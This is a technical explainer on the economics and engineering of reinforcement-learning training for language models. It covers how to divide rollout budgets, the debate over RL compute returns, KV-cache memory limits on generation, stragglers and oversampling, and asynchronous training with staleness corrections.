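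Nearly all of the evidence concerns single-answer mathematics. One run added code, and Khatri and colleagues left agentic tasks to future work. Research on games suggests caution about extending the curve to agentic tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing agents. They found that average reward was hard to extrapolate, but a rating based on simulated contests between agents extrapolated well over a hundredfold increase in compute. In one of the two games, however, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and they doubt that scaling laws exist for every RL environment.

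### Dividing a sampling budget

The return on extra compute also depends on how a developer spends it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 H200-hours to study this with three base models. They measure compute in rollouts, which can go towards more problems per step (P), more rollouts per problem (n) or more training steps (M):

C = P × n × M

For example, with 32 problems per step, a budget of about one million rollouts could cover 2,048 steps at 16 rollouts per problem or 64 steps at 512 rollouts per problem.

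Cheng and colleagues found that the best number of rollouts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off. With 32 problems per step, it levelled off at about 512 on a fairly easy problem set, and values up to 2,048 were no better. On hard problems it levelled off sooner, because many of the extra rollouts went to problems the model never solved. The number of problems per step mattered less. Changing it moved the validation score by 1.9% on the easy set and 2.2% on the hard set, compared with 9.2% and 3.1% for the number of rollouts per problem.

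On easy problems, extra rollouts mainly made the model more consistent, so it succeeded on all four attempts more often. On hard problems, they helped it find rare successes, so it solved more problems at least once. Cheng and colleagues also argue that training on many problems at once causes interference, in which an update that helps with one problem undoes progress on another. More rollouts per problem spread the improvement more evenly.

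Khatri and colleagues found that the number of rollouts per problem had almost no effect, but they tested only 8 to 32 rollouts and kept the total batch size fixed. Cheng and colleagues tested 8 to 2,048, so the two results are compatible.

Rollouts within a step can run in parallel on separate GPUs, but training steps have to run one after another. As long as extra rollouts per problem still help, a developer can therefore use a larger compute budget by adding GPUs instead of running for longer. The size of the problem set limits how many rollouts per problem are useful. With 6,000 problems, 512 rollouts per problem gave the best results at high budgets. With 500 problems, 256 worked best, and at 512 the model overfitted, so its validation score fell.

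### The case that RL compute has poor returns

A developer can also improve a reasoning model's answers by using more compute at inference to let the model write for longer before it answers. Toby Ord concludes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the benefit of 100 times more inference compute.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. They plot AIME scores against RL compute and inference compute, each over an increase of about 100 times. More inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from roughly 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases in RL compute, compared with two in inference compute.

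Ord finds the same slope in a later OpenAI chart, where a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute between early o1 training and the end of o3 training raised the score from about 26% to 88%. He also notes that o3, trained with roughly ten times as much RL as o1, needed about a third as many tokens for the same performance. This fits his rule, since half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale is about threefold. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but Ord has no figure for its RL compute, so he can only say that another tenfold increase would fit.

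On this view, scaling RL was worthwhile only because RL started with so little compute that a tenfold increase barely changed the training total. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 and that other leading developers were close. He expected RL compute to grow another 10 or 100 times before further growth became too expensive.

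Ord also estimates that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute, would require a million times more RL compute. This claim is much weaker because it combines his ratio with two earlier estimates that 100 times more training is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference, and one of those comes from board games.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that when a model can solve a task by thinking for longer, extra inference often uses compute more efficiently than extra RL. It also accepts that RL makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well, which makes each use more expensive.

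Its first objection is that this expense does not last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that costs generally fall five- to tenfold each year. At the tenfold rate, a $50,000 task would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that the trend may partly reflect small distilled models that do better on benchmarks than on real work. Even if the trend holds, it addresses Ord's concern about the cost of using these models but does not settle whether RL compute has poor returns.

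The second objection is that Ord read his slopes from a few points on OpenAI charts that gave no absolute compute figures, and that better algorithms can change the slope. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If OpenAI's RL line became twice as steep, the rise from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more RL compute, the same increase as for inference, instead of 10,000 times more. But ScaleRL's runs were far smaller than OpenAI's, and part of its advantage over GRPO was a higher ceiling and better stability, so the comparison does not show that OpenAI could double its slope.

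The measured facts in this exchange are the AIME scores, the relative amounts of compute on OpenAI's charts and the FrontierMath token counts. The rest is inferred or estimated, including how much RL compute OpenAI used in absolute terms and how much RL algorithms have improved since o3. Epoch AI says only that progress has "likely" been considerable. The evidence shows that RL had lower returns than inference on AIME for o1 and o3, but it is not enough to support 10,000 as a general exchange rate.

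### New environments

Ord's RL curves come from one mathematics competition, and the ScaleRL ceiling comes from one collection of problems. RL can teach a model skills those problems don't require, so a developer may have good reason to buy more RL compute even after progress on one task set stops.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of continuing to train a small model, ProRL-1.5B-v2. Its developers had already trained it for more than 20,000 H100 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems, until its performance levelled off. A further 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points. Training it instead on 400 new environments raised the average by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, more than 20 times the improvement per GPU-hour.

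Each of the 400 environments is a program that generates problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. It moves on to harder problems once the model gets 90% right. The new training therefore differed from the old in the variety of tasks and how their difficulty adjusted, and separate experiments suggest that both helped. When the difficulty range was fixed and too low, the model eventually solved everything and learning stopped. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, more environments always led to better results on 50 unseen environments. Even a single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the benefit came from variety rather than the amount of data.

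*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found something similar with an 8B model. Training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments improved its mathematics more than training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. *EnvFactory* (2026), which covers training models to use tools, found that going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. The paper describes this as diminishing returns, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller gain would be expected even without diminishing returns.

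In ScaleRL's long run, the second 50,000 GPU-hours produced about 5% of the available gain. If a new task set followed the same curve, using those hours on it instead would produce 93% of the gain available there. This rough estimate assumes that the new training does not damage the old skills. The joint run on mathematics and code mildly supports that assumption, since its mathematics ceiling was within the margin of error of the mathematics-only run's.

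New environments require money and labor as well as GPU-hours. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Preparing ordinary training problems can also take a lot of compute. According to Zeng and colleagues, DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, took 127,000 GPU-hours to build, more than the longest ScaleRL run. Zeng and colleagues built all 400 of their environments by hand because the ones they tried generating with leading language models were too unreliable, with ambiguous instructions and checkers that could not handle the variety of answers.

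## Why generating model answers takes most of the GPU capacity

Generating rollouts takes most of the GPU time in a typical RLVR run. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) puts the share at 75–80% of post-training time, and *Venus RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of over 70%. Both papers introduce systems that speed up rollouts, so the researchers had a reason to study runs where generation was slow. But two experiments by Chen and colleagues imply a similar share, about 80%.

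Generating answers takes longer than training on them because the generator spends most of its time reading memory. The amount of arithmetic can't explain the difference, since training on a token takes about three times as much as generating it (six FLOP per active weight instead of two).

### One token at a time

To generate a token, the GPU reads each active weight from memory and uses it for two floating-point operations (FLOP), one multiplication and one addition. At 16-bit precision a weight occupies two bytes, so a single rollout needs one FLOP per byte read, a ratio called arithmetic intensity. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) compares this with Nvidia's H100, which can perform 989.5 trillion FLOP a second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes, or 295 FLOP per byte. A single rollout therefore uses at most about 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, however good the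 software is.

Batching raises this ratio. With 100 rollouts in a batch, the GPU does 100 FLOP per byte of weights, and at about 295 rollouts arithmetic speed replaces memory bandwidth as the limit. The H200, which Chen and colleagues used in both experiments, has the same peak arithmetic speed but reads memory faster, at 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so it reaches this threshold at about 206 rollouts.

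Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-235B has 128 experts (separate blocks of weights) and uses 8 of them for each token. Different tokens use different experts, so if the choices were spread evenly, 63 rollouts would together use 98% of the experts at every step. The GPUs would then read nearly all 235 billion weights, even though each token uses only 22 billion. The batch would have to reach 206 × 235/22 ≈ 2,200 rollouts before arithmetic became the limit.

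Batching doesn't make reading the KV cache more efficient. The model relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so the GPU has to read the rollout's whole cache at every step. Each rollout has its own cache, so adding a rollout increases reading and arithmetic in the same proportion. Singh calculates an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte for this part of the work, or 8 in models where eight attention heads share each set of stored values. As rollouts get longer, the caches make up more of the reading, and larger batches help less.

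The trainer avoids the problem because it processes each finished rollout in one pass. For a rollout of 32,000 tokens at 16-bit precision, it performs about 32,000 FLOP per byte with a model that uses all its weights. With Qwen3-235B, it performs about 3,000, which is still about 15 times the H200's threshold. The network or a shortage of memory can slow the trainer, but memory bandwidth rarely does.

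### How many rollouts fit on eight H200s

Memory capacity keeps batches of long rollouts far below 2,200. The size of the KV cache follows from the model's design:

KV bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per value

The 2 is there because each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. A KV head is one such pair, and the head size is the length of each list. Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the model, gives 94 layers and 4 KV heads on its model card. With a head size of 128 and two bytes per value:

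2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes per token

This is 188 KiB, the same figure as in *Sebastian Raschka’s LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of model designs.

Chen and colleagues' run probably needed twice as much memory for each rollout. They ran each copy of the model on eight H200s and split the attention calculation across all eight. The model has only four KV heads, so the inference software, vLLM, stores each head on two GPUs. Each token then takes up 385,024 bytes, and a 32,000-token rollout takes up 12.3 GB.

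The model's weights come to about 235 GB at 8-bit precision, and eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, according to GMI Cloud's *Best GPU Cloud for Running Qwen3 Inference at Scale* (2026). The software can't use all of that for caches. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, assumes vLLM's default limit of 92% of GPU memory and sets aside 2.5 GB per GPU for working values. With the same allowances, the calculation is:

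| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Memory of eight H200s | 1,128 GB |
| Usable at vLLM's default limit | 1,038 GB |
| Weights at 8-bit precision | −235 GB |
| Working values | −20 GB |
| Left for the KV cache | 783 GB |
| Cache for one 32,000-token rollout | 12.3 GB |
| Full-length rollouts that fit | 63 |

Without the duplicated heads, 127 would fit.

Batching does little to reduce memory reads per token when the caches are this long. At full length, one step for all 63 rollouts reads 776 GB of cache and nearly all of the weights, about 1,010 GB in total, or 16 GB per token produced. A single rollout would need about 34 GB per token, so running 63 together only halves the reads per token. The GPUs do about 9 FLOP for every byte read, around 4% of the ratio needed to keep an H200's arithmetic units busy.

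If all 63 rollouts start together and run to 32,000 tokens, the GPUs take nearly nine minutes just to read the memory, even at their full rated bandwidth. Each GPU can therefore generate at most 490 tokens a second. Nvidia measured 8,784 tokens a second per GPU when pre-training the same model on 256 GB300s. The GB300 is a much faster chip, which explains part of the gap, but pre-training also did three times as much arithmetic per token as generation does.

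### Two runs limited by generation

Chen and colleagues published both experiments in June 2026. They trained the models on agentic coding tasks, with an 8-bit copy of the model in the generator and 16-bit weights in the trainer. The last row of the table, marked with a dagger, is calculated from the other rows.

| | Qwen3-235B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs generating rollouts | 192 H200 | 128 H200 |
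| GPUs training | 64 H200 | 128 H200 |
| Maximum rollout length | 32K tokens | 64K tokens |
| Main source of wasted rollouts | 60% of dispatched rollouts discarded | 55% of problems solved by every rollout |
| Time the trainer spent waiting | 30% | 74% |
| Generator GPU-hours per GPU-hour of active training† | 4.3 | 3.8 |

In the Qwen3-235B run, the trainer could process 2.75 rollouts a second, but the generator delivered only 1.95. A batch of 512 therefore took about 263 seconds to generate and 186 seconds to train on, which matches the 30% of the time that the trainer spent waiting. If output grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, the generator would have needed about 270 GPUs instead of 192 to keep the trainer busy.

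Improving the trainer's MFU of 10.5% would not have made the run faster, because the trainer would have finished each batch sooner and then waited longer for the next one. Chen and colleagues say they deliberately gave up some trainer efficiency in favour of the generator.

The tasks were also slightly too hard for the model. After the first training step, all 16 rollouts failed on far more problems, and the average reward then recovered slowly. Chen and colleagues think early exploration had pushed the model away from solutions it could previously find.

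GLM-5's tasks were too easy, so the generator filled the queue quickly but the filter removed much of its contents. As the model made more tool calls, its average response between calls also became about three times as long, and inference took up a growing share of the time needed to finish a rollout.

The easy tasks explain much, but not all, of the trainer's 74% wait. If every problem had produced a usable group, the generator would have delivered about 2.2 times as many rollouts, and the trainer would still have waited about 42% of the time. Part of the reason is that the trainer had as many GPUs as the generator, whereas in the Qwen3-235B run it had a third as many as the generator.

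In both runs, generator time was roughly four times active training time. The similarity may be a coincidence, because so much of the GLM-5 generator's output was useless. The ratio also depends on the trainer's efficiency. At a higher MFU, the Qwen3-235B trainer would have needed fewer GPU-hours for the same work, so generation would have taken an even larger share of the total. Chen and colleagues ran two more experiments with versions of Qwen3-235B. Generation was the bottleneck in both, and the trainer waited 30–60% of the time in one and 60% in the other.

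### Stragglers and oversampling

A straggler is a rollout that takes much longer than the others in its group or batch. GRPO can't calculate any of a group's advantages until its slowest rollout has finished. *Fast LLM Post-training* attributes stragglers to differences in problem difficulty, because some problems take many more tokens to solve than others.

A small fraction of very long rollouts can delay a large fraction of groups. In one of the additional runs by Chen and colleagues, which used groups of eight, 3–8% of rollouts reached the 128K-token limit. If these had been scattered at random, 22–49% of groups would have contained at least one. The real share was probably lower, since a hard problem tends to produce several long rollouts in the same group. One slow rollout took 7,500 seconds, more than two hours.

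Stragglers also waste the capacity of the GPUs that are still running. As shorter rollouts finish, the batch shrinks, so a GPU produces fewer tokens each time it reads the model's weights. *Beat the long tail* (2025) measured this shrinkage in a representative RL setup, where the number of active rollouts fell sharply after only about 100 tokens.

One remedy is oversampling, in which the generator starts more rollouts than the trainer needs and discards the unfinished ones once it has enough. Chen and colleagues did this in the Qwen3-235B run, where the generator started about 1,280 rollouts to obtain 512 and discarded the other 60%. The 24 copies of the model could have held about 1,500 full-length rollouts in total, so the extra ones fit.

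The discarded rollouts probably used less than 60% of the generator's time, because most of them had not finished and some had failed with errors. Oversampling still uses extra computation to reduce waiting. It also changes what the model learns from, because the longest attempts are the most likely to be cut off, and hard problems need long attempts more often.

In agentic tasks, rollouts pause to run commands, and many systems leave a paused rollout's place in the batch empty until the result comes back. Zhang and colleagues profiled a coding workload with room for 64 rollouts on each worker and found that, on average, only 76.5% of the places were active. A generator can fill the gaps with other rollouts, but their caches take up memory that the paused rollouts' caches also need. If the software evicts a paused rollout's cache to make room, the GPU has to recompute it when the rollout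 resumes.

Filling every gap can delay training, because the generator may make a little progress on many groups without finishing any of them. Zhang and colleagues instead predict how much of each rollout is left to generate and prioritize groups that are likely to complete the next batch. Their system trained 1.07 to 3.26 times as fast as slime, a widely used open-source RL framework, and 1.06 to 4.24 times as fast as RollFlash. The gains vary widely with the workload and come partly from improvements to the sandboxes.

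### Why longer reasoning costs more than its length suggests

RLVR tends to make models write longer chains of reasoning, so the same batch of problems takes more compute as training goes on. A rollout twice as long needs twice as many generation steps. The later steps are also slower, because each one rereads a longer cache.

In the Qwen3-235B example, with 63 rollouts running together, a 16,000-token rollout requires about 109 terabytes of memory reads, 49 from its cache and 60 from its share of the weights. Doubling the length to 32,000 tokens quadruples the cache reads to 197 terabytes and doubles the weight reads to 119, so the total nearly triples to 316. For much longer rollouts, where cache reads dominate, doubling the length would almost quadruple the total.

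Longer rollouts also take up more cache memory, so fewer fit at once. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide to running a newer and much larger Qwen model, reports that 70 GiB of cache memory can serve 506 requests of 9,240 tokens but only 25 requests of 262,144 tokens. A generator sized for the first day of training can therefore be too small a week later if rollouts have grown longer, even with the same model and batch size.

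In an agentic run, some of the growth in context comes from tool output. Reading a token of this output takes less GPU time than generating one, but it still slows the generation of every later token.

### Reducing the cost of generation

Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the bytes the GPU has to read for them and frees memory for caches. In the example above, 16-bit weights would reduce the number of full-length rollouts that fit from 63 to 44. Red Hat AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-FP8-dynamic*, an 8-bit version of Qwen3-235B-A22B, needs about half the memory and can let the GPU multiply matrices about twice as fast. It averaged 73.76 on six benchmarks, compared with 73.75 for the original.

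Those benchmarks mostly require short answers, so they are a weak test for errors that build up over a 32,000-token rollout. In RL, an 8-bit generator can also widen the gap between its token probabilities and those of a 16-bit trainer. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, much smaller numerical differences lowered the performance ceiling.

Developers can also compress the cache. At one byte per value, 127 full-length rollouts would fit on the eight H200s. Singh finds that simple compression methods lose quality increasingly fast below 4 bits.

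Newer models are designed to cache less data per token. Raschka calculates 107 KiB per token for GLM-5, compared with 188 KiB for Qwen3-235B. In the larger DeepSeek V4 model, the part of the cache that grows with the text takes up under 10 KiB per token, about a twentieth of Qwen3-235B's, because the model compresses groups of tokens into single entries. A smaller cache could reduce the GPU capacity needed for generation more than any change to the inference software, but a developer has to choose this design before pre-training or retrain the model to work with a different kind of attention.

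Better memory management helps with any design. Older inference software reserved space for the longest answer a request might produce, which, according to Singh, wasted 60–80% of cache memory. Allocating space in small blocks as the text grows cuts the waste to below 4%. vLLM already does this, so the figure of 63 rollouts includes the saving. The 16 rollouts in a group can also share one copy of the prompt's cache, which saves the most memory when the prompt is long.

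In speculative decoding, a small draft model writes several tokens, and the main model then checks them all in one pass. Because the main model spends most of its time reading memory, checking four tokens takes little longer than writing one. The main model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects and continues from there. With a suitable acceptance rule, the output has exactly the same probability distribution as ordinary generation. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) emphasises this advantage, because the training signal depends on the rollouts coming from the model itself.

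vLLM reports that each user of Qwen3.8 receives text about 2.3 times as fast when the draft is three tokens long. If rollouts took 75–80% of a run's time and sped up by the same factor, the whole run would be 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller. Large batches leave less spare arithmetic for checking drafts, and the main model changes throughout training, so the draft model's guesses get worse unless the developer keeps updating it.

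Speculative decoding is particularly suitable for stragglers because the GPUs have plenty of unused arithmetic capacity when only a few rollouts remain. *Beat the long tail* also found that a model's attempts at a problem closely resemble its attempts from earlier passes through the data, so the old rollouts are a useful source of drafts.

**Reading and writing can run on separate GPUs.** Reading a prompt or a tool's output keeps the arithmetic units busy, while writing an answer mostly uses memory bandwidth. When both happen on the same GPU, one long input can delay every rollout being written there. In the GLM-5 run, Chen and colleagues therefore assigned 64 of the generator's GPUs to reading and 64 to writing. They report that this shortened the longest waits before a response began and "greatly boosts performance" in agentic RL, but they give no figure for the improvement.

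An H200 server normally connects eight GPUs through fast links, while Nvidia's GB300 racks connect 72. When more GPUs share one copy of a model's weights, each stores and reads fewer of them. If 72 H200-sized GPUs shared Qwen3-235B, each would hold about 3 GB of weights instead of 29 GB with eight, leaving about 27% more memory for caches. The benefit is probably larger for models whose weights barely fit on one server.

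The published RL runs on GB300s do not isolate this gain. Chen and colleagues used these chips but divided the generator into six groups of four GPUs, so they made no use of the rack's size. Groups of four do match Qwen3-235B's four KV heads, which avoids storing any head twice.

**Early pruning.** The generator can also stop a rollout that seems unlikely to be useful. Chen and colleagues list length limits, predictions from a value model and checks on intermediate results as ways to decide, but they give no measured gain. By the memory figures above, stopping a 32,000-token rollout halfway would save about two thirds of the GPU capacity it would have used, because the second half uses more than the first. A few of the pruned rollouts might have succeeded, and on hard problems those rare successes have the largest effect on the update.

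## How asynchronous training keeps GPUs busy

In synchronous training, the generator finishes a batch of rollouts and the trainer updates the weights before the next batch begins. The whole cluster has to wait for the slowest rollout, which wastes GPU time even if the generator is fast. In asynchronous training, the generator and the trainer work at the same time. This recovers much of the lost time, but the model then learns from rollouts generated by older versions of its weights.

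### One slow rollout in a synchronous run

In a hypothetical example, eight GPUs generate a batch of rollouts and then all switch to training. Seven finish generating after four minutes, but the eighth has one rollout that takes ten minutes. Training takes another two minutes.

| Minutes | GPUs 1 to 7 | GPU 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Generate rollouts | Generate rollouts |
| 4–10 | Idle | Finish one long rollout |
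| 10–12 | Train | Train |

The cycle takes 12 minutes, or 96 GPU-minutes, and the GPUs are busy for 54 of those. Generating rollouts takes 28 GPU-minutes on the seven GPUs that finish early and 10 on the eighth, and training takes 16. The remaining 42 GPU-minutes, or 44%, are idle. GPU 8 also uses very little of its arithmetic capacity between minutes 4 and 10, because it is generating a single rollout.

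If the GPUs could share the 54 GPU-minutes evenly, a cycle would take 6.75 minutes, so filling the idle time could make the run at most 1.8 times as fast.

Adding GPUs hardly shortens the cycle. Sixteen GPUs would cut training to one minute, but the long rollout would still take ten, so the cycle would only fall from 12 minutes to 11. Each GPU would also have fewer rollouts to process at once, which makes it less efficient. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) measured the output of an H100 running a 7B model and found that it rose almost in proportion to the number of rollouts, up to about 128. Two GPUs with 32 rollouts each are therefore not much faster than one GPU with 64.

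### Several updates from one round of generation

One remedy is to generate several batches of rollouts at once and then make several updates. GPUs that finish their short rollouts can start on others while the long ones continue. With four batches at a time, the eight GPUs in the example would need at least 19 minutes to generate and 8 minutes to train, so the four updates would take at least 27 minutes, or 6.75 minutes each.

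Only the first update uses on-policy data, meaning rollouts generated with the current weights. By the fourth update, the weights have changed three times since the rollouts were generated. This lag is called staleness, and stale rollouts are off-policy data.

Khatri and colleagues report that Qwen3's developers trained it by generating a batch of rollouts in each round and then making several updates on that batch. In Khatri and colleagues' version with eight updates per round, the generator produces 6,144 rollouts before the first update, and the last update uses data that is seven updates old. Piché and colleagues could make up to 32 updates per round, but training diverged at 64.

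### Changing the weights in the middle of a rollout

PipelineRL, which Piché and colleagues developed at ServiceNow, runs the generator and the trainer continuously on separate GPUs. Whenever the trainer finishes an update, the generator pauses briefly between tokens, receives the new weights over a fast network and continues the same rollouts. When a rollout finishes, another prompt takes its place, so the generator's batch stays full. The trainer starts its next update once enough finished rollouts have arrived.

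A long rollout can therefore contain text from several versions of the model. According to Khatri and colleagues, the generator keeps the KV cache entries computed with the old weights and continues from them with the new weights, so the cache is mixed too. Recomputing the old entries would remove this inconsistency but take extra GPU time.

In the eight-GPU example, five GPUs could generate while three train. Each batch would then take 7.6 minutes to generate and 5.3 minutes to train on, so the model would get an update every 7.6 minutes, 1.6 times as often as in the synchronous run. With six GPUs generating and two training, training would take 8 minutes, so updates would come every 8 minutes. The slower group determines the time between updates, and the faster group has to wait for it. This is why the trainers in the asynchronous runs by Chen and colleagues waited 30–74% of the time.

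The maximum lag is roughly the length of the longest rollout divided by the time between updates, rounded up. With a ten-minute rollout and an update every 7.6 minutes, the maximum lag is two updates. Doubling the number of GPUs in both groups would halve the time between updates to 3.8 minutes and raise the maximum lag to three updates. Adding GPUs therefore produces more training data per hour, but the data is staler.

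### Saving unfinished rollouts for later

The generator can also stop a long rollout, save it and resume it in a later batch. Chen and colleagues tested these partial rollouts on coding tasks with slime, an open-source RL framework. They used 64 H200s to generate rollouts and 32 to train. Slime stopped unfinished rollouts whenever it had the 64 finished ones it needed for a batch, and whenever the trainer sent new weights, every five steps.

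Partial rollouts keep the text already generated, which oversampling discards. However, Slime deleted the KV cache when it stopped a rollout, so the generator had to recompute it for the whole text before continuing. Recomputing the cache is much faster than generating the text, but an agentic rollout may already contain tens of thousands of tokens. The benefit is that the new weights compute the whole cache, whereas PipelineRL's cache mixes entries computed with old and new weights.

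Chen and colleagues also had to keep each rollout's sandbox alive while the rollout waited, and record which sandbox belonged to which rollout. They found no way to recover a sandbox that failed during the wait, so they marked its rollout as a failure. The trainer still waited 60% of the time. Partial rollouts let the next batch start sooner, but they do not speed up token generation.

### Correcting for old rollouts

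Stale rollouts reflect the old weights' token probabilities, so some tokens appear more or less often than they would in fresh rollouts. The trainer corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution by its importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. For example, if a token's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.4, it appears half as often in the stale data as it would in fresh data, so the trainer gives it a weight of 2.

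Rare tokens cause the problem. If a token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.05, its ratio is 50, and it can outweigh dozens of other tokens. Piché and colleagues therefore truncate the ratio at 5. This biases the update slightly, because the token counts for less than it should, but it keeps a few such tokens from dominating it. *DAPO*'s clipping is stricter and would exclude such a token from the update if the rollout succeeded.

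An exact correction for a whole rollout would multiply the ratios of all its tokens. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.001 each, the product is about 22,000. Many recipes avoid this by correcting each token separately, an approximation that ignores how likely the current weights would have been to produce the preceding text.

Piché and colleagues measure how much information survives the correction with the effective sample size. For *N* samples with weights *w*, it is:

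ESS = (Σw)² / (N × Σw²)

If four samples all have a weight of 1, their normalized effective sample size is 1. If three have a weight of 1 and the fourth has a weight of 5, it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 5)² / (4 × (1² + 1² + 1² + 5²)) ≈ 0.57, so the four are worth about 2.3 on-policy samples. In one experiment, PipelineRL had a higher maximum lag than any conventional run, but its effective sample size was similar to that of a conventional run with eight updates per round. Only the early tokens of long rollouts came from very old model weights, and later tokens came from newer ones.

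Researchers are still looking for better corrections. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes capping the average ratio in each group of rollouts. The method multiplies the ratios by factors between 0 and 1 to keep the average near or below 1. One ratio can stay large if the others in its group are small, which a fixed cap on every ratio would not allow.

### How much staleness training can tolerate

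Khatri and colleagues limited the lag by making the trainer wait if it got more than a set number of updates ahead of the generator. They describe eight as the best limit for training an 8B model on mathematics in their setup, and used it in ScaleRL. But their appendix reports that four and eight worked equally well, which is evidence that a lag of eight did no harm but not that it helped the model. Chen and colleagues allowed a lag of up to 16 updates in their Qwen3-235B and GLM-5 runs.

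A limit on lag that works in one run may fail in another because lag counts updates but not their size, which depends on the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the lag and the learning rate. They sent new weights to the generator every *S* updates, so with *S* = 8 the lag rose from 0 to 7 and then returned to 0. The highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/*S*. If it were 10⁻⁶ at *S* = 8, for example, it would be about 5 × 10⁻⁷ at *S* = 16.

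Lowering the learning rate can also delay a collapse without preventing it. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the reward suddenly dropped. A developer could see the reward rise for much longer and wrongly conclude that the run was stable. Song and colleagues recommend finding the limits with a few short trial runs, then choosing the interval and the learning rate together and checking them over the full planned length of the run.

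Their experiments used plain GRPO with no correction for staleness, mostly on models with 1 and 3 billion weights, so the exact limits probably don't carry over to large runs. The dependence on the learning rate is more likely to carry over, because the gap between the old and new weights is the sum of the updates in between. Khatri and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so their limit of eight may not apply at other learning rates. A developer who halves the learning rate to tolerate twice the lag may need more updates to learn the same amount, which would cancel part of the time saved.

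*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides a rollout's lag into the updates that happen while the model is writing it and those that happen while the finished rollout waits for the trainer. Filtering out rollouts by a measure that accounts for this difference gave better validation results on mathematics than unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of the time savings. The distinction is useful because a developer can shorten the queue by moving GPUs from the generator to the trainer, but lag during writing depends on how long the rollouts take.

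### Different software, different probabilities

Even when the generator and trainer have identical weights, small differences between inference and training software keep the importance ratio from being exactly 1. These differences matter most for rare tokens. If the generator calculates a probability of 0.0010 for a token and the trainer calculates 0.0013, the ratio is 1.3. This is above *DAPO*'s limit of 1.28, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient in a successful rollout.

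In principle, the ratio also corrects for this difference, because it uses the probability with which the generator drew the token. But the difference still adds noise to every update, and a clipping rule applies to rounding differences and real changes in the model alike. Khatri and colleagues reduced the noise at its source by switching to 32-bit arithmetic in the output layer, where MiniMax had found the differences to be especially large.

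A synchronous run has this problem too, but asynchronous training makes it harder to diagnose because staleness and software differences both affect the same ratio. One way to separate them is to compare the two sets of probabilities on rollouts that the current weights have just produced, where staleness is zero.

### Files that an older model edited

In agentic tasks, the sandbox can also become stale. Suppose a model edits two files in a repository before slime pauses its rollout. When the rollout resumes, the trainer has updated the weights but the sandbox still contains those edits, so the new version of the model has to continue from edits it might not have made.

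If the tests then fail, GRPO gives the whole rollout a negative advantage, including the new version's sensible attempts to repair the old version's edits. The importance ratio does not fix this, because it adjusts for how likely each token was given everything before it, but not for how likely the current model would have been to leave the files in the state those edits produced.

Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to their model's low solve rate in the slime run, because many rollouts resumed just after weight updates. They did not compare against fresh sandboxes, and hard problems could also explain the result. Changing weights in the middle of a rollout, as PipelineRL does, must cause some of the same trouble in agentic tasks. The gap is probably smaller there because the rollout doesn't spend time in storage.

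### Sending weights over long distances

PipelineRL sends new weights after every update, so it needs a fast connection between the trainer and the generator. Asynchronous training can keep the generator busy even when the connection is slower, because the generator continues to produce samples with its old weights during the transfer, though the delay makes those samples more stale.

Sending GLM 4.7's weights at 50 gigabits a second, for example, takes at least 115 seconds, according to Liu and colleagues' figures. If an update took three minutes, each set of weights would arrive before the next was ready, and the transfer would add about one update of lag. At 4 gigabits a second, the transfer would take 24 minutes, or eight updates. If lag were limited to eight updates, the transfer would use up the whole limit before the generator wrote any tokens with the new weights.

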